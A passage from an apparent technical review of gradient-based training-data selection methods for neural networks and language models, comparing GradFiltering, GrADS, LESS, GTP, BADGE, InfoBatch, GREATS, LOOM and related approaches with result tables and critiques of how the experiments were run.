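2. In each epoch, record the norm of every example's gradient with respect to each set of adapters.
3. Average the five norms to get G₁ for the first epoch and G₂ for the second. Let V₂ be the variance of the five norms in the second epoch.
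4. Score the example as below, and keep the highest-scoring examples.

score = (G₁ − G₂)/G₁ × 1/V₂

Small constants in both denominators prevent division by zero. Yuan's team call the score a gradient signal-to-noise ratio, but it is unrelated to the ratio of the same name in generalisation theory. The noise here is the variation between five sets of adapters on a single example.

The first factor is the *relative* fall in average norm, which stops examples with large gradients from dominating the ranking. The second factor strongly favours examples whose gradients are small in the second epoch, because variance grows with the square of the norm. Suppose one example's average norm falls from 10 to 6 and another's from 2 to 1.2, so both fall by 40%. If the standard deviation of each example's five norms is a tenth of their average, V₂ is 0.36 for the first example and 0.0144 for the second,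 and their scores are 1.1 and 28.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4, two instruction datasets with 52,000 pairs each. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 5%, 10% or 15% of the pairs, training either adapters or all the parameters. Two other language models compared each fine-tuned model's answers to 298 prompts with those of a model trained on all the data. The score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score above 1 means that the model trained on the subset won more often than it lost. The main baseline was Superfiltering, which also uses GPT-2 and ranks pairs by how little the request helps the model predict the response. The table gives the results for 10% subsets when all the parameters were trained.

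| Dataset and model | Random | Superfiltering | GradFiltering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7B | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Alpaca, 13B | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, 7B | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, 13B | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Across all subset sizes and both kinds of training, GradFiltering matched or beat both random selection and Superfiltering in 19 of 24 settings. Its advantage is clear over random selection but mostly tiny over Superfiltering, where a difference of 0.01 is about three prompts out of 298. In two of the other five settings, GradFiltering scored 1.01 and Superfiltering 1.15.

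Human judges also compared the 13-billion-parameter models trained on 10% of the data with those trained on all of it, using 100 prompts per dataset. The models trained on the selected data won 44, tied 19 and lost 37 on Alpaca, and won 49, tied 8 and lost 43 on Alpaca-GPT4. Margins this small could easily be chance. The results are decent evidence that a tenth of the data is enough, but little evidence about the selection method, because the judges saw no answers from a model trained on a random tenth.

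The ablation, in which Yuan's team removed parts of the score, is more informative. Ranking by the raw fall, G₁ − G₂, did worst overall. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10% of Alpaca, the reported differences imply these results:

| Score used for selection | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw fall | 0.85 |
| Relative fall | 0.93 |
| Raw fall divided by variance | 1.05 |
| Relative fall divided by variance (GradFiltering) | 1.16 |
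| Random selection | 0.95 |

Here, neither version of the fall beats random selection unless the score also divides by the variance. However, the raw fall did as well as the full score for the larger model on the same amount of Alpaca. The variance term still appears to account for much of the score's advantage, possibly just because it favours small gradients. Ranking by variance alone would have tested this, but the ablation doesn't include it.

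Yuan and colleagues also report that training loss falls faster on their subset than on Superfiltering's. This comparison is weak because each loss is measured on different examples, and loss would also fall faster on a subset of easy examples. Their reply that the judged responses also improved is fair, but it doesn't rule out that easy examples are the useful ones in these datasets.

### GrADS and typical gradients

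*Learn More, Forget Less* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) directly compares small and large gradients on specialist question answering. It introduces GrADS, a method that keeps the examples with the most common gradient sizes. GrADS trains the model on all the data for one epoch and records each example's gradient sizes at the input embedding layer and the output layer. It averages each over the tokens and adds the two averages. It then estimates the density of examples across these totals and keeps those in the densest regions. Because the gradients are taken with respect to the layers' outputs, not their parameters, the total is a proxy for the gradient norm, as EL2N is.

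The reasoning is that the model has nothing left to learn from examples with very small gradients, examples with very large gradients are often noisy, and those with typical gradients represent the domain. The team fine-tuned three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on Chinese questions and answers about medicine, law and finance. The table gives results for one of them, Qwen1.5-7B, trained on half of each dataset. METEOR measures how well the words of an answer match those of a reference answer, and higher scores are better.

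| Training data | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.3 | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| Random half | 12.0 | 26.8 | 17.3 |
| Half with the largest gradients | 10.0 | 23.5 | 14.0 |
| Middle half | 14.9 | 33.4 | 22.3 |
| Half with the smallest gradients | 15.0 | 33.7 | 23.4 |
| Most common gradient sizes (GrADS) | 15.4 | 36.0 | 24.9 |
| Most common perplexities | 14.7 | 30.7 | 23.3 |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients did worse than training on a random half in all three domains, while training on those with the smallest did much better. GrADS comes close to simply keeping the examples with the smallest gradients. If we rank the examples from smallest gradient to largest, those that GrADS keeps are on average 27% to 36% of the way up, compared with 25% for the smallest half. Applying the same rule to perplexity also easily beats training on the full dataset (last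 row), so much of the benefit doesn't depend on using gradients.

These improvements depend partly on the metric. On ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with the reference, GrADS beat the full dataset by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. GPT-4o also rated GrADS above the full dataset, for example 4.2 against 3.3 out of 5 in law, but the team reports no such ratings for random halves.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GrADS reduces catastrophic forgetting, the loss of general skills during specialised training. Before training on the medical data, Qwen1.5-7B answered 65% of questions correctly on C-Eval, a general exam in Chinese. Afterwards it answered 11% correctly with the full dataset, 15% with a random half and 21% with GrADS. Even with GrADS, its score fell by about two-thirds. Part of the improvement over the full dataset comes from training for fewer steps, since a random half also reduced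 forgetting.

### LESS and alignment with a target

Neither GradFiltering nor GrADS uses the direction of a gradient. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, turned the one-step formula, which does, into the best-known gradient method for instruction tuning. It needs a few examples of the target task, and it works in five steps:

1. Train adapters on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each.
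2. At every checkpoint, compute each training example's gradient, adjusted for the way the Adam optimiser would rescale it. Compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products.
3. Compute and average the gradients of the target examples in the same way, separately for each subtask.
4. Score each training example by its gradient alignment with the target average, summed over checkpoints and weighted by the learning rate. If there are several subtasks, use the highest score.
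5. Train on the top 5%.

LESS uses cosine similarity instead of the dot product, which discards gradient norm almost entirely. It does this because averaging over tokens gives long answers smaller gradients, so a score that included the norm would favour short answers.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues used their method, LESS, to select from 270,000 instruction examples for three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and TydiQA (questions about passages in nine languages). They say that selecting 5% of the data with LESS consistently beats a random 5% by 2 to 5 points, but their table shows improvements of 0.6 to 3.7 points when each of three models scored its own data. The selected 5% also beat the full dataset in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

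For a Bengali question about a passage, methods based on word or representation similarity chose Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS chose an English example of the same kind of task.

Without its first step, the short training run, the method did barely better than random selection. Data selected using gradients from the pretrained model averaged 46.2 over the three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for the full method. BERT's early scores had failed in a similar way, so gradients seem to carry little information about new data until the model has had some training on it.

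### The problem of near-duplicates

LESS scores each example separately, so two copies of the same example get the same high score, although the second probably adds little. Xia, Malladi and colleagues list this as a limitation. In *Influential Language Data Selection via Gradient Trajectory Pursuit*, Deng, Li and Li (2024) show that it can be serious. They trained a small language model to choose actions in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, using subsets of 10,000 recorded moves. Many of these moves are nearly identical, because consecutive moves in a game share most of their text. The three top-ranked examples under a LESS-style score all began with the same goal in the same room.

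Their own method, GTP, chooses the subset jointly, looking for a small set of examples whose weighted gradients add up to the average target gradient. After each round, it subtracts what the chosen examples account for and searches for others that match the remainder. A duplicate of a chosen example matches nothing that remains, so adding it would not improve the match. The clustering method, G-DIG, groups similar gradients and samples from every group, so it selects for a form of gradient diversity. The table gives the percentage of correct moves, and the model trained on all 10,000 examples reached 85.6%.

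| Share kept | Random | LESS-style ranking | Gradient clusters | GTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.7 | 38.9 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| 10% | 61.3 | 41.6 | 58.4 | 72.1 |
| 15% | 71.7 | 42.4 | 70.1 | 77.2 |
| 20% | 80.5 | 43.2 | 75.6 | 82.1 |

Ranking by alignment alone performs very poorly here. With this method, quadrupling the data improves accuracy by only four points, because most of the additions repeat examples already selected. Covering many gradient directions works better, but it beats random selection only for the smallest subset. GTP beats random selection at every subset size, though by less than two points at 20%. This fits the one-step formula, because GTP is the only one of these methods designed to match the sum of the gradients.

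Deng and colleagues also ran GTP on the LESS benchmarks with Mistral-7B. Their scores for LESS and random selection are identical to those the LESS paper reported using 5% of the data, whereas GTP used 0.5%. Deng and colleagues include the model's scores before fine-tuning, which the main LESS results leave out.

| Training data | MMLU | BBH | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62.4 | 57.7 | 52.2 |
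| Full dataset | 60.4 | 53.0 | 57.7 |
| Random 5% | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| LESS, 5% | 61.8 | 56.0 | 60.3 |
| GTP, 0.5% | 62.0 | 60.0 | 64.5 |

On MMLU and BBH, fine-tuning on data selected by LESS made the model worse, but by less than fine-tuning on a random selection or the full dataset did. On TydiQA, the data selected by LESS improved the model.

### Norm and alignment at equal budget

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, object that size-based methods such as GrADS can't distinguish a harmless gradient from a harmful one, because a medical example's gradient can be typical in size and still oppose the gradient for arithmetic. Similarly, they object that LESS checks whether an example helps the target but not whether it harms anything else.

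The OGS method averages the gradients of 300 to 500 general examples in mathematics, factual knowledge and instruction following. It gives priority to specialist examples whose gradients are nearly perpendicular to this average. A small proxy model computes the gradients, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning selects the cluster of examples to draw from next. OGS also replays general examples that conflict with the specialist training.

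The perpendicular rule is an odd match for the argument behind it. The paper's theorem shows that, to first order, the most aligned examples are best for general skills. But the score is 1 minus the *absolute* cosine, so it penalizes examples that would help general skills as much as those that would harm them.

Their main experiment still usefully compares methods with the same 10% budget. The specialist score averages tests in medicine, law and finance, and the general score averages tests in mathematics, knowledge and science.

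| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, specialist | Llama-3.1-8B, general | Qwen3-8B, specialist | Qwen3-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 61.6 | 53.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |
| Random | 47.9 | 59.0 | 51.9 | 69.1 |
| Perplexity | 49.5 | 58.8 | 53.2 | 68.5 |
| LESS (alignment) | 55.3 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
| GrADS (size) | 55.8 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 70.5 |
| OGS | 57.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

LESS and GrADS score nearly the same on the specialist tests, seven or eight points above random selection. On the general tests, LESS falls three to five points below random selection, while GrADS stays slightly above it. These results support the objection to LESS much more strongly than the objection to GrADS, because GrADS preserved general skills better than every method except OGS.

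OGS also has an advantage over the other methods because it can replay general data. Without replay, it scored 59.5 on the specialist tests and 71.2 on the general ones with Qwen3-8B, close to GrADS on both. Some of its general examples also come from the same benchmarks as the tests. Training on the full dataset scored about four points higher than OGS on the specialist tests for both models, although Zhang and colleagues describe OGS's specialist results as comparable or better.

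The GrADS experiments also include LESS, this time with half the data. For Qwen1.5-7B, GrADS was ahead on METEOR by 0.5 points in medicine, 2.3 in law and 0.9 in finance, while LESS was ahead on ROUGE-L in law and finance. In both comparisons, selecting by gradient size and selecting by alignment therefore work about equally well on the target skill, even though the first ignores direction and the second ignores size. Neither study includes a method that selects for gradient diversity. The ALFWorld experiment does, but it has no method based on gradient norm, so none of these studies compares all three at an equal budget.

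### Random selection at scale

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, argue that data selection methods look good mainly because researchers test them on small datasets from a single source. They retested several methods on two much larger collections, OpenHermes 2.5 (over a million examples from 16 sources) and the English part of WildChat (over 440,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT). The methods included LESS, two measures of quality or difficulty that the model computes itself, selection by highest loss, and two methods that aim for diversity. Nearly all of them struggled to beat random selection by a significant margin. On the BBH benchmark, methods that had improved results on their original datasets of 10,000 to 300,000 examples did poorly against random selection on a million examples.

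They conclude that diversity matters more than quality when data comes from many sources. Ranking by a single score can fill the subset with one kind of example, which a random sample avoids. Pandia and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their results with difficulty scores. However, the diversity methods in this study measured spread in the model's internal representations or in how well the text compresses, so the conclusion may not extend to gradient diversity. The much simpler method of choosing longer examples gave the most reliable improvement, and it helped most with weaker base models such as Llama 3 8B.

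The result is weaker evidence against LESS than against the general-purpose scores, because LESS finds data for a specified skill and Xia, Yu and colleagues were interested in models that handle many different tasks. If no skill matters more than the others, alignment with a target helps much less.

The computation needed for selection is a more general difficulty. LESS computes a gradient for every example at four checkpoints, which takes about as many forward and backward passes as training on the dataset for four epochs. For 270,000 examples, this took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. GrADS trains on the full dataset for an epoch before choosing what to keep. If the same model is used for scoring and training, neither method saves computation in a single run, and a fair comparison at equal compute would allow training on far more randomly selected data.

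Scoring data with a smaller model reduces the computation needed. GradFiltering needs only GPT-2, and GrADS scores from a model with 1.8 billion parameters worked for one with 14 billion. Xia, Malladi and colleagues found that even data selected with a 14-million-parameter model was useful for training much larger models in the same family. LESS also saves computation by storing gradients that can be reused for any number of target tasks, and choosing a new subset takes less than a minute.

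The objection about scale is harder to answer with the existing results. GradFiltering beat random selection on pools of 52,000 examples, GrADS on pools of at most 40,000, and GTP on 270,000, all well short of a million.

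## Experiments that choose examples during training

LESS, GrADS and EL2N pruning each score the data once and then train on a fixed subset. Other methods recompute their scores during training, so they can skip an example the model already handles well and bring it back later. Researchers can reuse a one-off score across many training runs, but rescoring adds computation to every run, so a method that needs fewer training steps may still take longer.

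### Importance sampling against the clock

Katharopoulos and Fleuret tested their sampler, which draws examples in proportion to the last-layer bound on the gradient norm, under a fixed time limit. For the CIFAR experiments, they also based the learning-rate schedule on elapsed time so that every method finished its schedule. Test error was 7.9% with their sampler and 8.7% with uniform sampling on CIFAR-10, and about 32% and 34% on CIFAR-100. Training loss differed much more. With their sampler, it was less than a tenth of the loss with uniform sampling on CIFAR-10 and about a third on CIFAR-100. Sampling by loss also sped up training on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 only sampling by the gradient bound beat uniform sampling.

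The gain was largest in fine-tuning. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned to classify indoor photographs into 67 categories, and after half an hour its error was 28.1% with importance sampling and 33.7% with uniform sampling. A pretrained network soon classifies many of the images correctly, which makes the gradient norms very unequal. The variance theorem predicts the largest saving in this case. But 28.1% is close to the best result Katharopoulos and Fleuret expected on this dataset, so uniform sampling may have just needed longer to reach it.

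Scoring a large batch to pick a small one requires an extra forward pass for every candidate. *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (Salaün, Huang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by storing a score for every example. The method updates a score only when its example appears in a batch, using outputs the network has already computed. After each epoch it adds a small constant to every score so that the sampler never permanently excludes an example. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

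| Sampling method | CIFAR-100, equal steps | CIFAR-100, equal time | Tiny ImageNet, equal steps | Tiny ImageNet, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 72.6 | 73.8 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| By loss | 40.2 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| Katharopoulos and Fleuret | 62.0 | 60.8 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| Stored scores | 74.3 | 74.3 | 48.1 | 48.5 |

Stored scores beat uniform sampling by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The 2018 method falls far behind even at equal steps, so scoring time can't be the reason. Salaün and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to storing the scores, and say that their score and the earlier one are highly correlated. Their results don't fit this explanation, because when they used the 2018 score in their algorithm, accuracy on CIFAR-100 at equal steps was 43.6%, about 30 points lower than with their own score. For a classifier, both scores should equal the length of the error vector,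 p − y, so their version of the baseline probably computed something else. This makes the low figures weak evidence against the original method. Stored scores are also useful only if the model sees each example several times.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *How Important is Importance Sampling for Deep Budgeted Training?*, found little benefit from any such method when the number of steps was fixed in advance. They trained ResNet-18 with 20%, 30% or 50% of the steps of a full run. One sampler favoured images whose correct label the network had, on average, given a low probability. This score is related to the length of the error vector and requires no extra computation. With 30% of the steps, this sampler reached 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.5% and 72.7% for uniform sampling.

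Selective backprop, which runs a forward pass on many images and trains mainly on those with high loss, did slightly better, with 94.1% and 73.1%. But the step count left out its extra forward passes, and on CIFAR-100 selective backprop took 91 minutes, compared with 47 for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling with 50% of the steps reached 73.9% and would have taken less than 91 minutes.

Variety mattered more than which images were chosen. Drawing a new random subset every epoch gave much better accuracy than using a fixed subset, whether random or carefully selected. With a stronger data augmentation that combines patches from four images into one, uniform sampling reached 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 30% of the steps, compared with 75.4% for a full run with standard augmentation. Importance sampling added almost nothing to the gain from stronger augmentation. These samplers did not reweight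 the examples they drew, so the variance theorem does not apply to them, although Arazo and colleagues note that reweighted versions gave similar results in earlier work.

### Active learning and expected gradient length

In active learning, inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive. The researcher buys labels for one batch of examples, retrains the model and uses it to choose the next batch. Examples are useful here if they raise accuracy with as few labels as possible. An example's gradient depends on its label, so a gradient score used to choose examples has to be computed without the label.

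Expected gradient length, which Settles and Craven developed with colleagues in 2008, averages over the possible labels. It computes the gradient norm for each one and weights it by the probability p_y that the model gives to that label:

expected gradient length = Σ p_y ‖g_y‖

For the last layer of a classifier, the norm for label y has a simple form, where h is again the model's internal summary of the input:

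‖g_y‖² = (Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y) ‖h‖²

Suppose there are two classes and h has length 1. If the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, the norm is 0.71 for either label, so the weighted average is also 0.71. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the norm is 0.14 for the likely label and 1.27 for the unlikely one, and the weighted average is 0.25. The score is therefore higher for examples the model is unsure about. But like LESS, it scores each example separately, so the top-ranked examples may be near-copies of each other.

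### How BADGE selects a batch

Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, introduced BADGE to select gradients that are both large and spread out. It works as follows:

1. Buy labels for 100 random examples and train a model on them.
2. For every unlabelled example, pretend that the model's most likely label is correct.
3. Compute the last-layer gradient for that label. It consists of one copy of h per class, multiplied by that class's entry in the error vector.
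4. Pick one gradient at random. Then pick the others one at a time, each with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest gradient already in the batch. This procedure is known as k-means++ seeding.
5. Buy labels for the chosen examples, retrain from scratch and return to step 2.

Step 2 uses the predicted label because, by the norm formula, the label with the highest probability gives the smallest norm. The result is a lower bound on the gradient norm for the true label, whatever that label turns out to be. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, BADGE uses 0.14. BADGE scores examples before they are labeled, so wrong labels can't inflate its scores as they inflate GraNd's.

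Step 4 balances gradient size against spread without a setting to tune. Suppose four candidates have gradients (3, 0), (3, 0.1), (0, 2) and (0.1, 0), and the first pick is (3, 0). The squared distances of the others are 0.01, 13 and 8.41, so their chances of being picked next are about 0.05%, 61% and 39%. The near-copy, (3, 0.1), will almost certainly be left out. The tiny gradient, (0.1, 0), still has a fair chance, but confident examples all have gradients near zero, so picking one makes the rest unlikely to be picked.

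Ash and colleagues tested BADGE on seven datasets with three types of network, labeling examples in batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. They ran each of the 33 resulting settings five times. The baselines were random selection, three uncertainty measures, a diversity method called Coreset that chooses examples spread across the network's features, and a method that switches between confidence-based selection and Coreset.

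BADGE had the best overall record, but simpler methods matched it in many settings. With batches of 100 or 1,000, choosing the examples with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes did equally well. With batches of 10,000, that method got worse, probably because larger batches can contain more near-copies, and Coreset was among the best. On harder data, Coreset was often worse than random choice when the network was not designed for images, because the network's features carried little useful information. Choosing for diversity tended to work better in early rounds and choosing for uncertainty in later ones, a change that a single score computed before training couldn't have revealed.

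These experiments don't cleanly separate the effects of gradient norm and gradient diversity. None of the baselines ranks examples by gradient norm alone, and Coreset measures spread in features rather than gradients. Selecting by uncertainty is close to selecting by norm, though, because the norm of BADGE's gradient is an uncertainty measure multiplied by the length of h. The results therefore suggest that adding spread helps most when batches are large. BADGE has since become a common way to choose batches of examples to label, according to *STENCIL* (2024).

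### InfoBatch

When every example already has a label, the aim is to save computation. *InfoBatch* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this by skipping some of the examples the model has already learned. It records each example's most recent loss, and at the start of an epoch it skips a random half of the examples with below-average loss. It gives the remaining low-loss examples double weight, so the average gradient stays approximately the same as on the full dataset. For the last eighth of training, it uses all the data.

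InfoBatch reweights examples in the same way as importance sampling. It scores them by loss rather than gradient norm, but it relies on the score mainly for low-loss examples, where loss and gradient norm agree best.

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 when each method skips 30% or 50% of the training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 30% | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-100, 30% | CIFAR-100, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
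| Fixed random subset | 94.6 | 93.3 | 73.8 | 72.1 |
| Fixed subset by EL2N | 95.3 | 95.1 | 77.2 | 72.1 |
| New random subset each epoch | 94.8 | 94.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| All data, fewer epochs | 94.8 | 94.6 | 77.0 | 76.9 |
| InfoBatch | 95.6 | 95.1 | 78.2 | 78.1 |

Training on everything gives 95.6% and 78.2%, so InfoBatch loses no accuracy when it skips 30% of training. When it skips half on CIFAR-100, it beats EL2N by six points but beats a shorter run on all the data by only 1.2. At 70%, its lead over the shorter run shrinks to 0.2 points. Comparing InfoBatch only with EL2N would therefore greatly overstate its benefit. The two random rows use no score and the same number of images per epoch, but drawing a new subset each epoch adds more than three points on CIFAR-100 over keeping the same one. Part of the advantage of any method that changes its subset during training may therefore come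 from the change itself.

On ImageNet, InfoBatch cut the training time of a ResNet-50 from 17.5 hours to 10.5 on a server with eight GPUs and reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for the full run. Choosing the examples took about ten seconds in total, whereas computing EL2N scores took longer than the full training run. With a stronger training recipe that reached 78.4% accuracy, Qin and colleagues could skip only 20% of the training.

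### GREATS and the largest gradients

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GREATS*, choose examples at every step of training a language model. They draw a batch of candidates, keep half for the update, and aim for the largest fall in loss on a few validation examples. If the update already contains a set S of examples, the gain from adding candidate z is approximately

η g(z) · g(v) − η² g(z) · H Σ g(s)

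where v is a validation example, the sum runs over the examples s in S, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The first term is the one-step formula. The second is an interaction term, which lowers the score of a candidate whose gradient resembles those already in the update. The method picks the best candidate, adjusts the other scores and repeats, so a second copy of an example is worth less than the first.

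Computing H is impractical for a large model, so Wang and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which turns the interaction term into ordinary dot products. This term also has an extra factor of the learning rate η, so if η is 0.00001 and the gradients have similar lengths, it is about 100,000 times smaller than the first term and can hardly change the ranking, unless the code rescales it. Most of the benefit may therefore come from alignment with the validation examples.

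The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on nine MMLU subjects, with five validation examples, and for Mistral 7B on TydiQA, with ten.

| Examples used in each update | MMLU | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| Half with the largest gradient norms | 50.4 | 53.4 |
| Half with the highest loss | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Half chosen by GREATS | 54.2 | 55.0 |

Training on the half of each batch with the largest gradients was no better than using the whole batch on MMLU and slightly worse on TydiQA. Wang's team suggest that some large gradients come from corrupted text that the model cannot learn. However, this method used half as much data as the whole batch, and without a random half for comparison, it is unclear whether choosing by norm helped. GREATS improved the loss only marginally when Wang's team pretrained a small GPT-2 model with validation text from the same source as the training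 text.

### Leave-one-out gradient matching

GREATS needs validation data. Gradient matching avoids this by choosing a weighted subset whose combined gradient is close to the average gradient of the whole candidate batch. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, point out a flaw in this approach, which is that every example helps to set the target used to judge it. The dot product of example j's gradient with the average of a batch of B examples is

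(1/B) Σ gᵢ · gⱼ

and the sum includes ‖gⱼ‖², the example's own squared gradient norm. An example with a large, unusual gradient therefore gets credit for agreeing with itself. Their method, LOOM, compares each example with the average of the *other* examples only.

Suppose a batch contains three gradients equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 3). The average is (0.75, 0.75), so ordinary matching scores the first three at 0.75 each and the outlier at 2.25. With leave-one-out averages, the first three score 0.67 and the outlier scores 0. The leave-one-out score is also an unbiased estimate of the example's dot product with the average gradient of the whole data distribution, because the other examples are an independent sample from it.

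Chen, Luo and colleagues also work out when half a batch is better than all of it. They give each example a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the true average gradient divided by the variance of that example's noise. If all examples carry the same signal, the best half with ideal weights beats the equally weighted batch when

(mean ratio of the best half) / (harmonic mean of all ratios) > 2

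If half of the examples have a ratio of 1 and the others have a ratio of 0.1, the left side is 5.5 and selection helps. If the others have a ratio of 0.5, the left side is 1.5 and using the whole batch is better. In real fine-tuning batches, the left side was between 2 and 6 and rose during training. Across seven models and four tasks, LOOM's improvement over using the whole batch had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the left side.

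Their experiments compare norm, spread and alignment at an equal budget, which the studies of one-off selection do not. They fine-tuned language models on general knowledge, science questions, mathematics and programming, keeping 64 of 128 candidates at each step. The table gives average accuracy over the four tasks and four runs. DivBS selects examples to represent the batch without overlapping one another, so it combines matching with gradient diversity.

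| Examples used in each update | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random 64 | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| 64 with the largest gradient norms | 52.7 | 67.0 |
| DivBS | 53.9 | 68.3 |
| GREATS | 54.6 | 68.9 |
| LOOM | 56.5 | 70.9 |

Choosing by gradient norm performs practically the same as choosing at random. DivBS beats random choice by about one and a half points but still does worse than training on the whole batch, while GREATS beats random choice by about two points and LOOM by four. This is strong evidence against taking the largest gradients in fine-tuning, but not against importance sampling, which samples examples in proportion to their norm and reweights them. Both this study and *GREATS* cite Katharopoulos and Fleuret for their norm baseline, but keeping the top half by norm is a different method from importance sampling.

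In ablations with Llama, putting each example's own gradient back into its target, with everything else the same, lowered the average from 56.5 to 53.7. Ranking examples by signal-to-noise ratio without checking for redundancy lowered it only to 55.9, so excluding each example's own gradient mattered far more than avoiding redundancy.

A test with corrupted data supports the explanation. The team replaced 20% of the responses with responses to other prompts. Corrupted examples made up 44% of those chosen by highest loss, 28% of those chosen by a standard matching method, 10% for GREATS and under 4% for LOOM.

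Favouring examples that agree with the batch has a drawback when rare examples matter. In a mixture of the four training sets, LOOM gave too little weight to the smallest one, so the team had to compute separate targets for each source. Near-copies in a batch also increase one another's agreement with the batch, which brings back the self-credit problem. When the test differed from most of the training data, as with TydiQA in a mixed pool of instructions, GREATS did better because its validation examples contained information the batch lacked.

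### Counting the cost of scoring

LOOM trains on half of each batch but saves no computation, because it must compute the gradients of all 128 candidates before choosing. It adds 5.4% to the time per step. Reweighting all 128 gradients instead of dropping half gave almost the same accuracy (56.6 against 56.5), so the benefit comes from better weights rather than from a smaller dataset.

The time needed to score examples also depends heavily on the implementation. In a test with a small GPT-2 model, GREATS processed 4.2 examples per second when it computed each example's gradient separately, compared with 76.2 for ordinary training. A faster version processed 71.3. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of an input vector a and an error vector b, so this version can calculate the dot product of two gradients as (a · a′)(b · b′) without computing the full gradients. Both versions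 choose the same examples. A comparison at equal running time can therefore favour whichever method has the more efficient code.

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, describe how learning rate schedules can bias comparisons between training methods. Models usually reach their best accuracy only after the learning rate has fallen to nearly zero. If a new method finishes its schedule early and the researcher measures the ordinary run at that moment, the ordinary run is still mid-schedule and looks worse than one planned to end then. The same problem can affect claims about reaching a given accuracy sooner. LOOM matched the final accuracy of ordinary training in 60% of the time, but an ordinary run planned for that length might have come close.

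Kaddour and colleagues gave every method the same amount of computing time and fitted the learning-rate schedule to it. They pretrained BERT models with selective backprop and with RHO loss, which prioritizes examples on which the model's loss is much higher than that of a small model trained on held-out data. After 24 hours, validation loss was 2.10 for ordinary training, 2.18 for selective backprop and 2.16 for RHO loss. The 24 hours did not include the time needed to train RHO loss's small model, which gave that method an advantage.

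They then repeated a 12-hour experiment without counting selection time, even though selection made the RHO runs more than five times as long. RHO loss reached a slightly lower validation loss than ordinary training (2.19 against 2.21) but scored lower on a set of language-understanding tasks (77.2 against 77.8), and selective backprop gave no clear improvement on either measure. Excluding the selection time therefore did not reveal a benefit, but both methods choose examples by loss, so the result doesn't rule out gains from gradient scores.

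## Experiments on choosing problems for reinforcement learning

GREATS and LOOM rescore examples as the model changes, but the examples stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the training text changes too, because the model writes it. The model makes several attempts, often 8 or 16, at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training step then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Writing the attempts takes a lot of computation, so researchers want to skip problems from which the model would learn nothing.

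### How the gradient depends on the pass rate

A problem's pass rate p is the probability that the current model solves it in one attempt. The reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p).

To see how this affects the gradient, let s be the direction that makes a given attempt more likely (the gradient of the log of its probability). Let s₁ be the average of s over right attempts and s₀ its average over wrong ones. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and the problem's gradient is the average of advantage times s. With many attempts the group's average is p. A share p of the attempts are right and have advantage 1 − p, while a share 1 − p are wrong and have advantage −p. So

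problem's gradient = p(1 − p)s₁ − (1 − p)p s₀ = p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)

The reward variance multiplies the difference between right and wrong attempts. The variance is largest when half the attempts succeed (p = 0.5). If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and so is the gradient.

GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(p(1 − p)). *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that this division changes the multiplier to √(p(1 − p)). The paper also shows that all G attempts get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

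| Pass rate | Multiplier without division | Multiplier in GRPO | Chance that 16 attempts give no gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 85% |

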